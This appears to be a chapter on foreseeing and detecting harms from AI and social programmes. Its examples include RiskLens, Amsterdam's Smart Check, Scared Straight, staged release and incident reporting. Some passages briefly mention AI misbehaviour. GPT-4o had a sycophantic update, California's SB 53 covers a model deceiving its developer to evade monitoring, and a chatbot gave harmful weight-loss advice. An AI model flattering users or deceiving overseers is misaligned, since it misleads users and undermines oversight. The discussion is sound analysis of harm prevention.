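*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers, published over about ten years, that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. The number of such papers rose from about two a year before 2021 to 15 in 2024. Only 10 of the 59 aimed mainly to anticipate threats and risks. Another 22 set out to learn what people needed or valued, 12 invited marginalised groups to imagine their own technologies, 10 tried to provoke ethical reflection, and 5 explored how people saw a new device.

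The 10 papers on threats include one on a role-playing game that helps software developers spot security problems and one on the risks that internet-connected devices pose to children. In another, people used scenarios to foresee harms from AI, and one participant said clients hated how abstract other AI ethics tools were. Concreteness helps if it gets a team to take a harm seriously. The review classified the papers by aim and by how far they involved participants, but it did not examine whether the imagined harms later occurred or whether anyone avoided them.

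In one of these exercises, a workshop method called Future Ripples, participants start from a "what if" and map its direct consequences, then the consequences of those, and so on. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology*, used it with 24 people to consider devices that record a touch, such as a hug, and replay it elsewhere. The participants were potential users, specialists in fields such as law and psychology, and touch-technology researchers. They predicted that touch at a distance would complicate consent and expose people to physical harassment. These predictions are plausible, but they can't yet be compared with outcomes because the technology is not widespread.

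Mapping consequences in stages may be most useful for harms that depend on what other people do next. If a group in Chicago had started with "What if officers attend six gunshot alerts a day in every district?", it would probably have foreseen by the second stage that officers would respond more slowly to other calls. It would still have needed staffing figures to tell whether the delay would be seconds or minutes.

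### Tools that suggest harms

Several research teams have built software to help designers think of harms. AHA! uses language models to generate examples of how a system's failures could affect different groups of people. BLIP extracts and sorts undesirable consequences of digital technology from online articles. Farsight looks for reports of past incidents that resemble what a developer is building. It also suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. The Farsight paper reports that people were better at identifying harms on their own after using the tool.

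In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026) start from five types of bias that an AI system can develop, including measurement bias, which covers bad proxies. They write a short story about each type, set in a particular field and involving a particular person. They then ask human participants and a language model which harms could follow, and sort the answers in a table by type of bias and people affected.

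They tried the method on disease diagnosis and hiring, and found that the harms people associated with a bias varied with the setting. These links are participants' perceptions, inferred from stories. The exercise can help a team see why a bad proxy would matter and to whom, but the developers of the care-management algorithm did not know their proxy was bad. To find out, they needed to compare the illnesses of patients with the same score.

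*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), one of the newest tools, in effect automates the search for analogies. It uses a collection of 2,034 reported AI incidents. When a user describes a product, OpenAI's GPT-4o classifies it by characteristics such as technology, field and intended users. The system then scores every incident by how many of these characteristics match and how similar the descriptions are. It shows the user the top five, with imagined scenarios and suggested precautions.

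For an email marketing tool, RiskLens chose an incident in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write phishing emails that could get past spam filters. A simpler system that compared only the descriptions chose one in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous physical challenge. Tang's team tested both systems on 50 products and had GPT-4o compare 246 pairs of incidents, without telling it which system had chosen which. GPT-4o preferred the RiskLens incident in 212 pairs (86.2%).

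The 86% figure does not measure accuracy at predicting harm. RiskLens had learned to reproduce GPT-4o's ratings of how relevant incidents were to products, using 50,000 rated pairs, while the simpler system had no such training. GPT-4o would therefore probably prefer RiskLens whether or not those ratings were good.

To check GPT-4o's choices, one of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and a second verified the judgments, which matched GPT-4o's on 86% of the pairs. This suggests that GPT-4o's judgments are not unusual, although the researchers had built the system. But the judges only chose the more relevant of two incidents. Both could be irrelevant, or relevant but no help in avoiding harm, and nobody followed the 50 products to see what went wrong with them. A later test on 150 newer products, again with GPT-4o as the judge, gave a similar result (85.3%).

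The team also watched 21 people use RiskLens, mostly graduate students and researchers who already knew about AI. Each drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used the system and then revised the diagram. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. The study had no control group, so part of the improvement may have come from thinking about the problem a second time. One participant said the incidents made a judgment that had begun as a gut feeling "more defensible", though a judgment can be easier to defend without being more accurate.

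In response to users' comments, the team added 13 characteristics, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. GPT-4o then preferred RiskLens in 91.4% of pairs. But GPT-4o was now judging by criteria drawn from the same comments, so this percentage is not comparable with the earlier one.

The team already has the data for a fairer test. Its first collection of products ends in October 2024, and the team has since added 1,688 incidents. Researchers could ask RiskLens to name the most likely harms for each of the older products, then check which products later appeared in incident reports and for what. Few of the products would appear, and the reports would miss many harms, but the score would compare predictions with harms that happened.

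### Reviews that authors and agencies must complete

A formal review could raise the chance that somebody changes the plan, the last figure in the opening calculation, if the reviewers have the power to require changes. The weakest kind of review requires only a written statement. In 2020 NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, required authors to describe the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. A year later it replaced the separate statement with a checklist. Authors wrote the statements after finishing their research, when it was too late to change much about how they had done it.

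Self-reporting also has a built-in weakness. Barnett and colleagues describe a study of model cards, which are documents about a trained model and its performance. Filling in the cards prompted people to deliberate about the ethics of their decisions, but these people recorded only the decisions they considered ethical. A later reader would get a flattering picture of what the team had worried about.

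Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has more force because researchers must complete it before they receive funding. Those who apply to participating grant programmes must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them, then discuss their answers with a panel of academics from several disciplines. After the first year, 58% of the researchers surveyed said that the review had influenced the design of their project. The survey was small, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 77%, and a changed design is not necessarily safer. Still, this is evidence that the review changed plans, and most of these practices lack such evidence.

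Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they automate decisions about the public. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system on one of four levels. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions gets 15% off its score, which would move a system that scores 55% from the third level (51–75%) to the second. The deduction is a sensible reward for real precautions, but departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, so a department that wanted to avoid the requirement for a human decision would have a reason to overstate its precautions.

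The European Union's AI Act contains a comparable duty. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. They must state who is likely to be affected, what harm might follow, what they will do if it occurs, and how people will oversee the system. The Act set the starting date as 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so there is no long record of these assessments to judge.

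The Dutch tax authority would have had to answer these questions about its risk model, and an honest answer might have revealed that the model used nationality. But the all-or-nothing rule caused much of the harm, and an assessment limited to the AI system could have missed it.

### Fifty years of environmental predictions

Governments have required written predictions of harm for much longer in environmental policy. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to assess the environmental effects of major projects, and many countries have copied the idea. Some researchers later compared the predictions with what had happened.

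Paul Culhane and colleagues (1987) checked forecasts from 29 American environmental impact statements. Fewer than a third of the forecasts were clearly accurate. Few were plainly wrong, but many were so vague that almost any result would have fit them. Ralf Buckley (1991) collected the Australian predictions that were specific enough to test and found an average accuracy of 44%, where 100% means the actual impact matched the prediction exactly. The predictions were less accurate when the damage was worse than expected.

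Vagueness is the easiest of these faults to correct. The prediction that "reviewers may occasionally make mistakes" is too vague to be proved wrong. If the school system in Baltimore County had predicted that "reviewers will cancel 95% of false alarms within two minutes, and police will not attend any cancelled alert", it would have known the prediction was wrong on the first evening it failed. To write a prediction this specific, its author also has to ask what would happen to a cancelled alert.

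A useful prediction can look like a mistake afterwards because people acted on it, as with a hospital alert that works. If an assessment predicts that a road will destroy a wetland and the developer moves the road, the wetland survives. An assessment can also be accurate without changing the project. To measure how much harm assessments prevent, researchers would need to compare similar projects with and without them, which is difficult when the law requires an assessment for every major project.

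### Asking the people affected

Designers often consult other experts, who may have the same blind spots. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of workshops on another touch technology, in which the experts tended to assume the technology would be beneficial, thought of only a narrow range of people, and treated risks mainly as technical problems. In the workplace study's survey, workers and developers wanted different things from the same tools, which is another reason to look beyond the design team.

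Consultation can give participants very little influence or a great deal. Of the 59 papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed, 21 asked participants only to rank options or give feedback, 13 let them alter what the researchers had made, 17 had them help create the scenarios, and only 5 gave them control over the result. Researchers who wanted to learn about people's needs tended to ask only for rankings or feedback, although this gives people the least chance to raise something the researchers had not thought of.

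Environmental policy again has a longer record of consultation than AI does. In 2008 the US National Research Council reviewed the evidence and concluded that public participation, when agencies do it well, improves both the quality and legitimacy of their decisions. There is good reason to think that consultation on AI brings up different concerns, but little evidence yet that it prevents harm. The people consulted may also lack the power to stop a project. In Amsterdam, a council representing welfare recipients opposed a fraud detection model, but the city went on to test it.

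Asking the people involved would probably have helped in some of the earlier cases. Doctors could have said what they would do with a high NarxCare score, and baristas could have explained how a week of irregular shifts affects childcare. In other cases, the people affected could not have known about the harm, as when the care-management algorithm passed over a Black patient who had no way to see that white patients with the same score were healthier. Designers can use consultation to find harms that people recognise from their own experience, but they need data analysis to find those that appear only in a comparison of thousands of records.

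### Which practice for which failure

The table below matches practices to the sources of failure in the earlier cases. The matches are inferences from how each practice works, because the experiments did not sort harms by cause.

| Source of failure | Practices that could help | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of facts somebody could obtain | Analogies, incident searches, consultation | Somebody has to ask the right question |
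| Bad proxy | A review that demands a comparison with the real goal | Discussion alone will not show how large the gap is |
| Careless reuse in a new setting | Structured analogies, with the differences listed | Performance in the new place remains a guess |
| Error about how people respond | Role-play, rehearsal, asking staff and users | People may act differently under pressure |
| Urgent interest | A premortem, then a reviewer who can delay the launch | The team may blame outside factors |
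| Basic value | Outside reviewers, exceptions agreed in advance | The reviewers may share the value |
| Predictions that change behaviour | Mapping consequences in stages | The size of the effect is hard to estimate |
| Composition effects | An estimate of the total load on the shared resource | No single deployer may have the figures |
| Harm that someone already foresees | A review that requires a written answer to objections | People can withhold the objection |

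Practices that take little time make sense even when the evidence for them is weak. If eight people spend an hour on a premortem, it takes one working day in total, and it would be worth that time if it prevented one serious mistake in several hundred launches. A premortem is a poor choice where people already know the problem, as at the Australian welfare department, where another list of risks would only have repeated what the lawyers had said.

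Training may help reduce one-sided testing, which was the problem at OpenAI and Facebook. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with most of the national risk analysts in one European country. A single training session made them less inclined to favour evidence for what they already believed. Such training could help a team notice that all its tests measure the result it wants, provided its managers are willing to wait for different tests.

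The table omits chance, in Merton's sense, because by definition no practice can foresee it. Teams will also miss some predictable harms, because each is very unlikely and there are too many to examine. A team can prepare for such harms without identifying them by deciding before launch who may switch the system off and how quickly they can do it.

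## Finding harm during and after launch

A team can discover a harm it did not foresee by trying the system on a limited number of people and comparing them with others who did not receive it. Two American programmes for young people show why the comparison matters. Both sounded so helpful that few people thought they needed testing.

### Two programmes that sounded helpful

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began giving aggressive talks to teenagers who were in trouble or seemed to be heading for it. The programme, called Scared Straight, was meant to frighten them away from crime. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit. More than 30 jurisdictions soon copied the idea, according to *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino,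 Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013). Such programmes were also cheap, costing less than a dollar per participant in Maryland.

The documentary had no comparison group. If 20% of similar teenagers would be caught offending over a year, only about 5% would be caught in any three months, so 16 out of 17 would stay out of trouble without visiting a prison.

A randomised trial supplies the missing comparison by using chance to decide who takes part. *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, a Cochrane review by the same researchers, covers nine such trials, with 946 young people in eight states. When the researchers pooled the seven trials that had usable official records, the odds of offending were 1.68 times as high among those who had visited a prison (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 20 of every 100 teenagers would have offended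 without the visit, about 30 of every 100 would offend after it.

The result held when the researchers left out a trial with poor randomisation, a trial that had lost many participants, or both. A gentler modern version might do better, but when the researchers searched in 2011, they found no trial more recent than 1992.

The evidence from the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study is less clear. Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, believed that a steady adult friend could keep a boy out of trouble. His staff paired 650 boys from working-class parts of two Massachusetts cities on 142 characteristics, then tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. From 1939 to 1945, counsellors visited about twice a month, tutored the boys, took them on trips and advised their families. The other boys received no special help. Wartime shortages reduced the study to 253 pairs,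 according to *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019).

Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. In the 1970s the criminologist Joan McCord traced nearly all the participants, by then in their forties. The men who had had counsellors were more likely to have committed two or more crimes, to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, and to have died before 35. In a recording played in Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, McCord recalled being so surprised that she redid the analysis from scratch. Many of the men remembered their counsellors warmly, and some thought they would have gone to prison without them.

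McCord's results may overstate the harm. Welsh, Zane and colleagues explain in *Cohort Profile* (2022) that her 1978 analysis ignored the pairing, although a second one in 1981 used it. They also cite a check of the boys' circumstances before the programme, in which the control group had a slight advantage on 19 of 20 measures. Assigning boys by coin toss can produce such a gap by chance, and it would make the programme look more harmful than it was.

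By the end of 2017, 72 years after the counselling stopped, the difference in deaths between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance (relative risk 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.11). That follow-up covered only deaths, so it could not show whether the differences in crime and drinking were real. The study is good evidence that the programme did not reduce crime and weaker evidence that it did harm, either of which would have surprised Cabot.

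### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare office worked harder than most deployers to foresee harm. Its staff check each benefits application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit a person's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would choose which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among them and treat different groups more equally.

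The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality and gender. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved it, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). But the Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates, wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. The council considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables and carried on.

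The city first tested the model on applications from the previous eleven months. Investigators checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The direction of the original model's bias depended on the measure used, according to figures in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
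|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the measure in the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, and it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women.

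To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. For example, it gave less weight to a case that had deserved investigation if the applicant had a non-Western nationality. This removed most of the gap between nationalities but widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. The city told the public in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than staff did.

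In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants. In November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

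The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If so, nobody could directly compare the model with the caseworkers.

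The extra flags probably arose because the model's threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. A gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated both groups alike.

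On the same assumptions, the city would have needed about 6,400 applicants for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months, which might have brought in roughly that many. The extra time would also have exposed thousands more people to a model that might be discriminating against them.

The case can be read as a failure of foresight, although the Participation Council had warned of discrimination, as had Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city (not the political scientist Frank de Zwart). He argued that reweighting by nationality could leave hidden biases against narrower groups, such as migrant women. The city went ahead, relying on tests whose results did not hold for live applications. Neither warning, as reported, pointed to a bias against Dutch nationals, so the critics could not have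 told the city what to correct.

The other reading is that the process worked, because the city tried the model on a limited number of people, found it inadequate and stopped. For the pilot itself, this reading is stronger. After months of consultation and testing, the city was wrong about how the model would behave, and it discovered the mistake through a few months of live use. The earlier testing was still worthwhile because it found the first and larger bias before the model affected anyone.

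The system was still unfair after the city stopped the pilot, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. By mid-2025, it had postponed a promised report on the subject several times.

### Silent trials and staged release

Amsterdam's first test resembled a hospital's silent trial, in which a model scores current patients but staff do not see the scores. Because nobody acts on the predictions, the hospital avoids the misleading accuracy figures that can follow deployment. It can also find missing data, an unfamiliar mix of patients or too many alerts to manage, without changing anyone's care.

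A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to alerts. If Baltimore County had run its gun detection silently for a year, it would have learned how common false alarms were, but not that a principal might misread a cancelled alert, because no principal would have received one.

Staged release can reveal such responses, because the system affects a few people under close supervision before it reaches more. Suppose a state lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of creams. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

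If the system chose badly for one patient in 50, there would be an 87% chance of at least one bad choice among the first 100 patients (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and the physician could block it. If it chose badly for one in 1,000, the chance would be 10% by the 100th patient and 39% by the 500th. These figures assume that the physician recognises every bad choice, but the physician may become less likely to notice one after dozens of good ones. The stages seem reasonable for acne creams, whose side effects are usually mild and reversible, but they would be far too short for a drug with a rare fatal reaction.

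### What a trial can miss

Much larger trials can also miss rare harms. If a harm affects one user in 1,000, the chance that none of 3,000 users suffers it is:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If a trial of 3,000 users finds no cases of harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, by the usual 95% standard. Among 100 million users, that would be 100,000 people. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 users with no cases.

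Harms that also occur without the system are harder to detect, because no individual case looks unusual. Suppose 1% of people have a mental health crisis in a given period, and using a chatbot raises this to 1.1%. A randomised trial would need about 163,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Among 100 million users, the increase would again mean 100,000 more people having a crisis.

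Adding participants to a trial does not help if it measures the wrong outcome. GPT-4o's sycophantic update did well in its A/B test, and participants in Cabot's counselling would probably have rated it well in a satisfaction survey. A trial that measures the wrong outcome would detect harm far less often than the 60% rate in the earlier pilot example.

### Collingridge's dilemma

McCord found signs of harm about 30 years after the counselling ended, too late to withdraw it. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know little about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission in the early days of motoring thought the most serious problem with cars was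 the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

He doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and recommended favouring decisions that people can correct cheaply later. In a hypothetical example, a city that replaces its caseworkers with a model gains €10 million if the model works and loses €20 million if it fails. Keeping enough caseworkers to switch back reduces the gain to €9 million but limits the loss to €3 million. On average, keeping them is better if the chance of failure is above one in 18 (about 5.6%), provided somebody notices the failure in time.

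The dilemma still applies to software, because the changes that people make around it are harder to reverse than the software itself. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day. The eating disorders charity NEDA could also take down its chatbot, Tessa, at once, but it was closing its helpline too. Amsterdam could stop Smart Check easily because it still had caseworkers who knew how to screen applications.

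The dilemma also does not excuse every late correction. Officials knew about Robodebt's central flaw before the scheme began, when changing the plan would have been easy.

### Learning from incidents

Harms that are too rare or slow to appear in a trial have to be found in ordinary use. Aviation's much-admired system for doing this grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots but not those at other airlines.

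Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Prompt reporting also generally protects them from penalties for unintentional violations. Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft, training and traffic control have improved too, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed. They are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does, because people choose what to report.

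Voluntary reporting systems can miss most harms, as they have in medicine. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often had not thought of an event as something to report. A low number of reports therefore does not establish that a hospital is safe, because its staff may seldom report harm.

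AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Definitions of an incident also differ. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but the European Union's AI Act requires reports only of "serious incidents" that have led to harm. The Act's reporting deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases.

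California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It covers some events before any harm occurs, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Under either definition, a school would not have to report that its principal almost passed a cancelled gun alert to the police.

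Reports from people matter even where companies monitor their systems automatically. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Tessa's weight-loss advice also became public because a user published it.

A report is more useful if it traces causes beyond the last person involved. Ezell and colleagues point to an aviation scheme that classifies causes at four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that preceded it, supervision, and the wider organisation. At Kenwood High School, the principal's report to the police officer would belong at the first level, and the policy of sending principals unverified alerts at the fourth. An investigation that stopped at the first level would recommend retraining the principal but leave the policy unchanged.

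### What makes withdrawal happen

Knowing about a harm does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Igho Onakpoya and colleagues (2016) studied 462 medicines withdrawn from sale between 1953 and 2013 because of adverse reactions. The median gap between the first report of a reaction and the first withdrawal was six years. Some delay is reasonable, since one report rarely proves that the drug caused the reaction.

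Scared Straight lasted even longer. Michigan had tested a similar programme as early as 1967, and by the early 1980s several trials had cast doubt on the idea. Yet in 2003 Illinois passed a law requiring Chicago's public schools to set up prison tours for pupils at risk of offending. A later television series, *Beyond Scared Straight*, became the highest-rated programme in its channel's history. The visits were cheap and popular, and many separate local bodies ran them, so no single decision could end them. Organisers could see that some teenagers stayed out of trouble after a visit, but they couldn't see that many of them would have done so anyway.

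Stopping was much easier in Amsterdam because the city had said beforehand what the pilot would measure, the old process was still available, and one official had to answer to the city council. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Continuing was the greater political risk for him, whereas the officials behind Robodebt risked more by stopping, because it threatened the promised savings.

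A few cases are not enough to establish which of these conditions matters most, but a deployer can arrange all of them before launch with little effort. It can write down which result would lead it to stop the system, how many people it must observe to measure that result, and who will decide whether to stop. That person should not stand to lose a budget or a bonus by stopping the system.

The stopping rule also has to be one that a trial can satisfy. Groot Wassink ended Smart Check because the city could not be certain that it had prevented unintentional discrimination, but no pilot could have provided that certainty. The city could have given the model a test it could pass or fail by setting a limit on the difference between groups and using a sample large enough to measure that difference.
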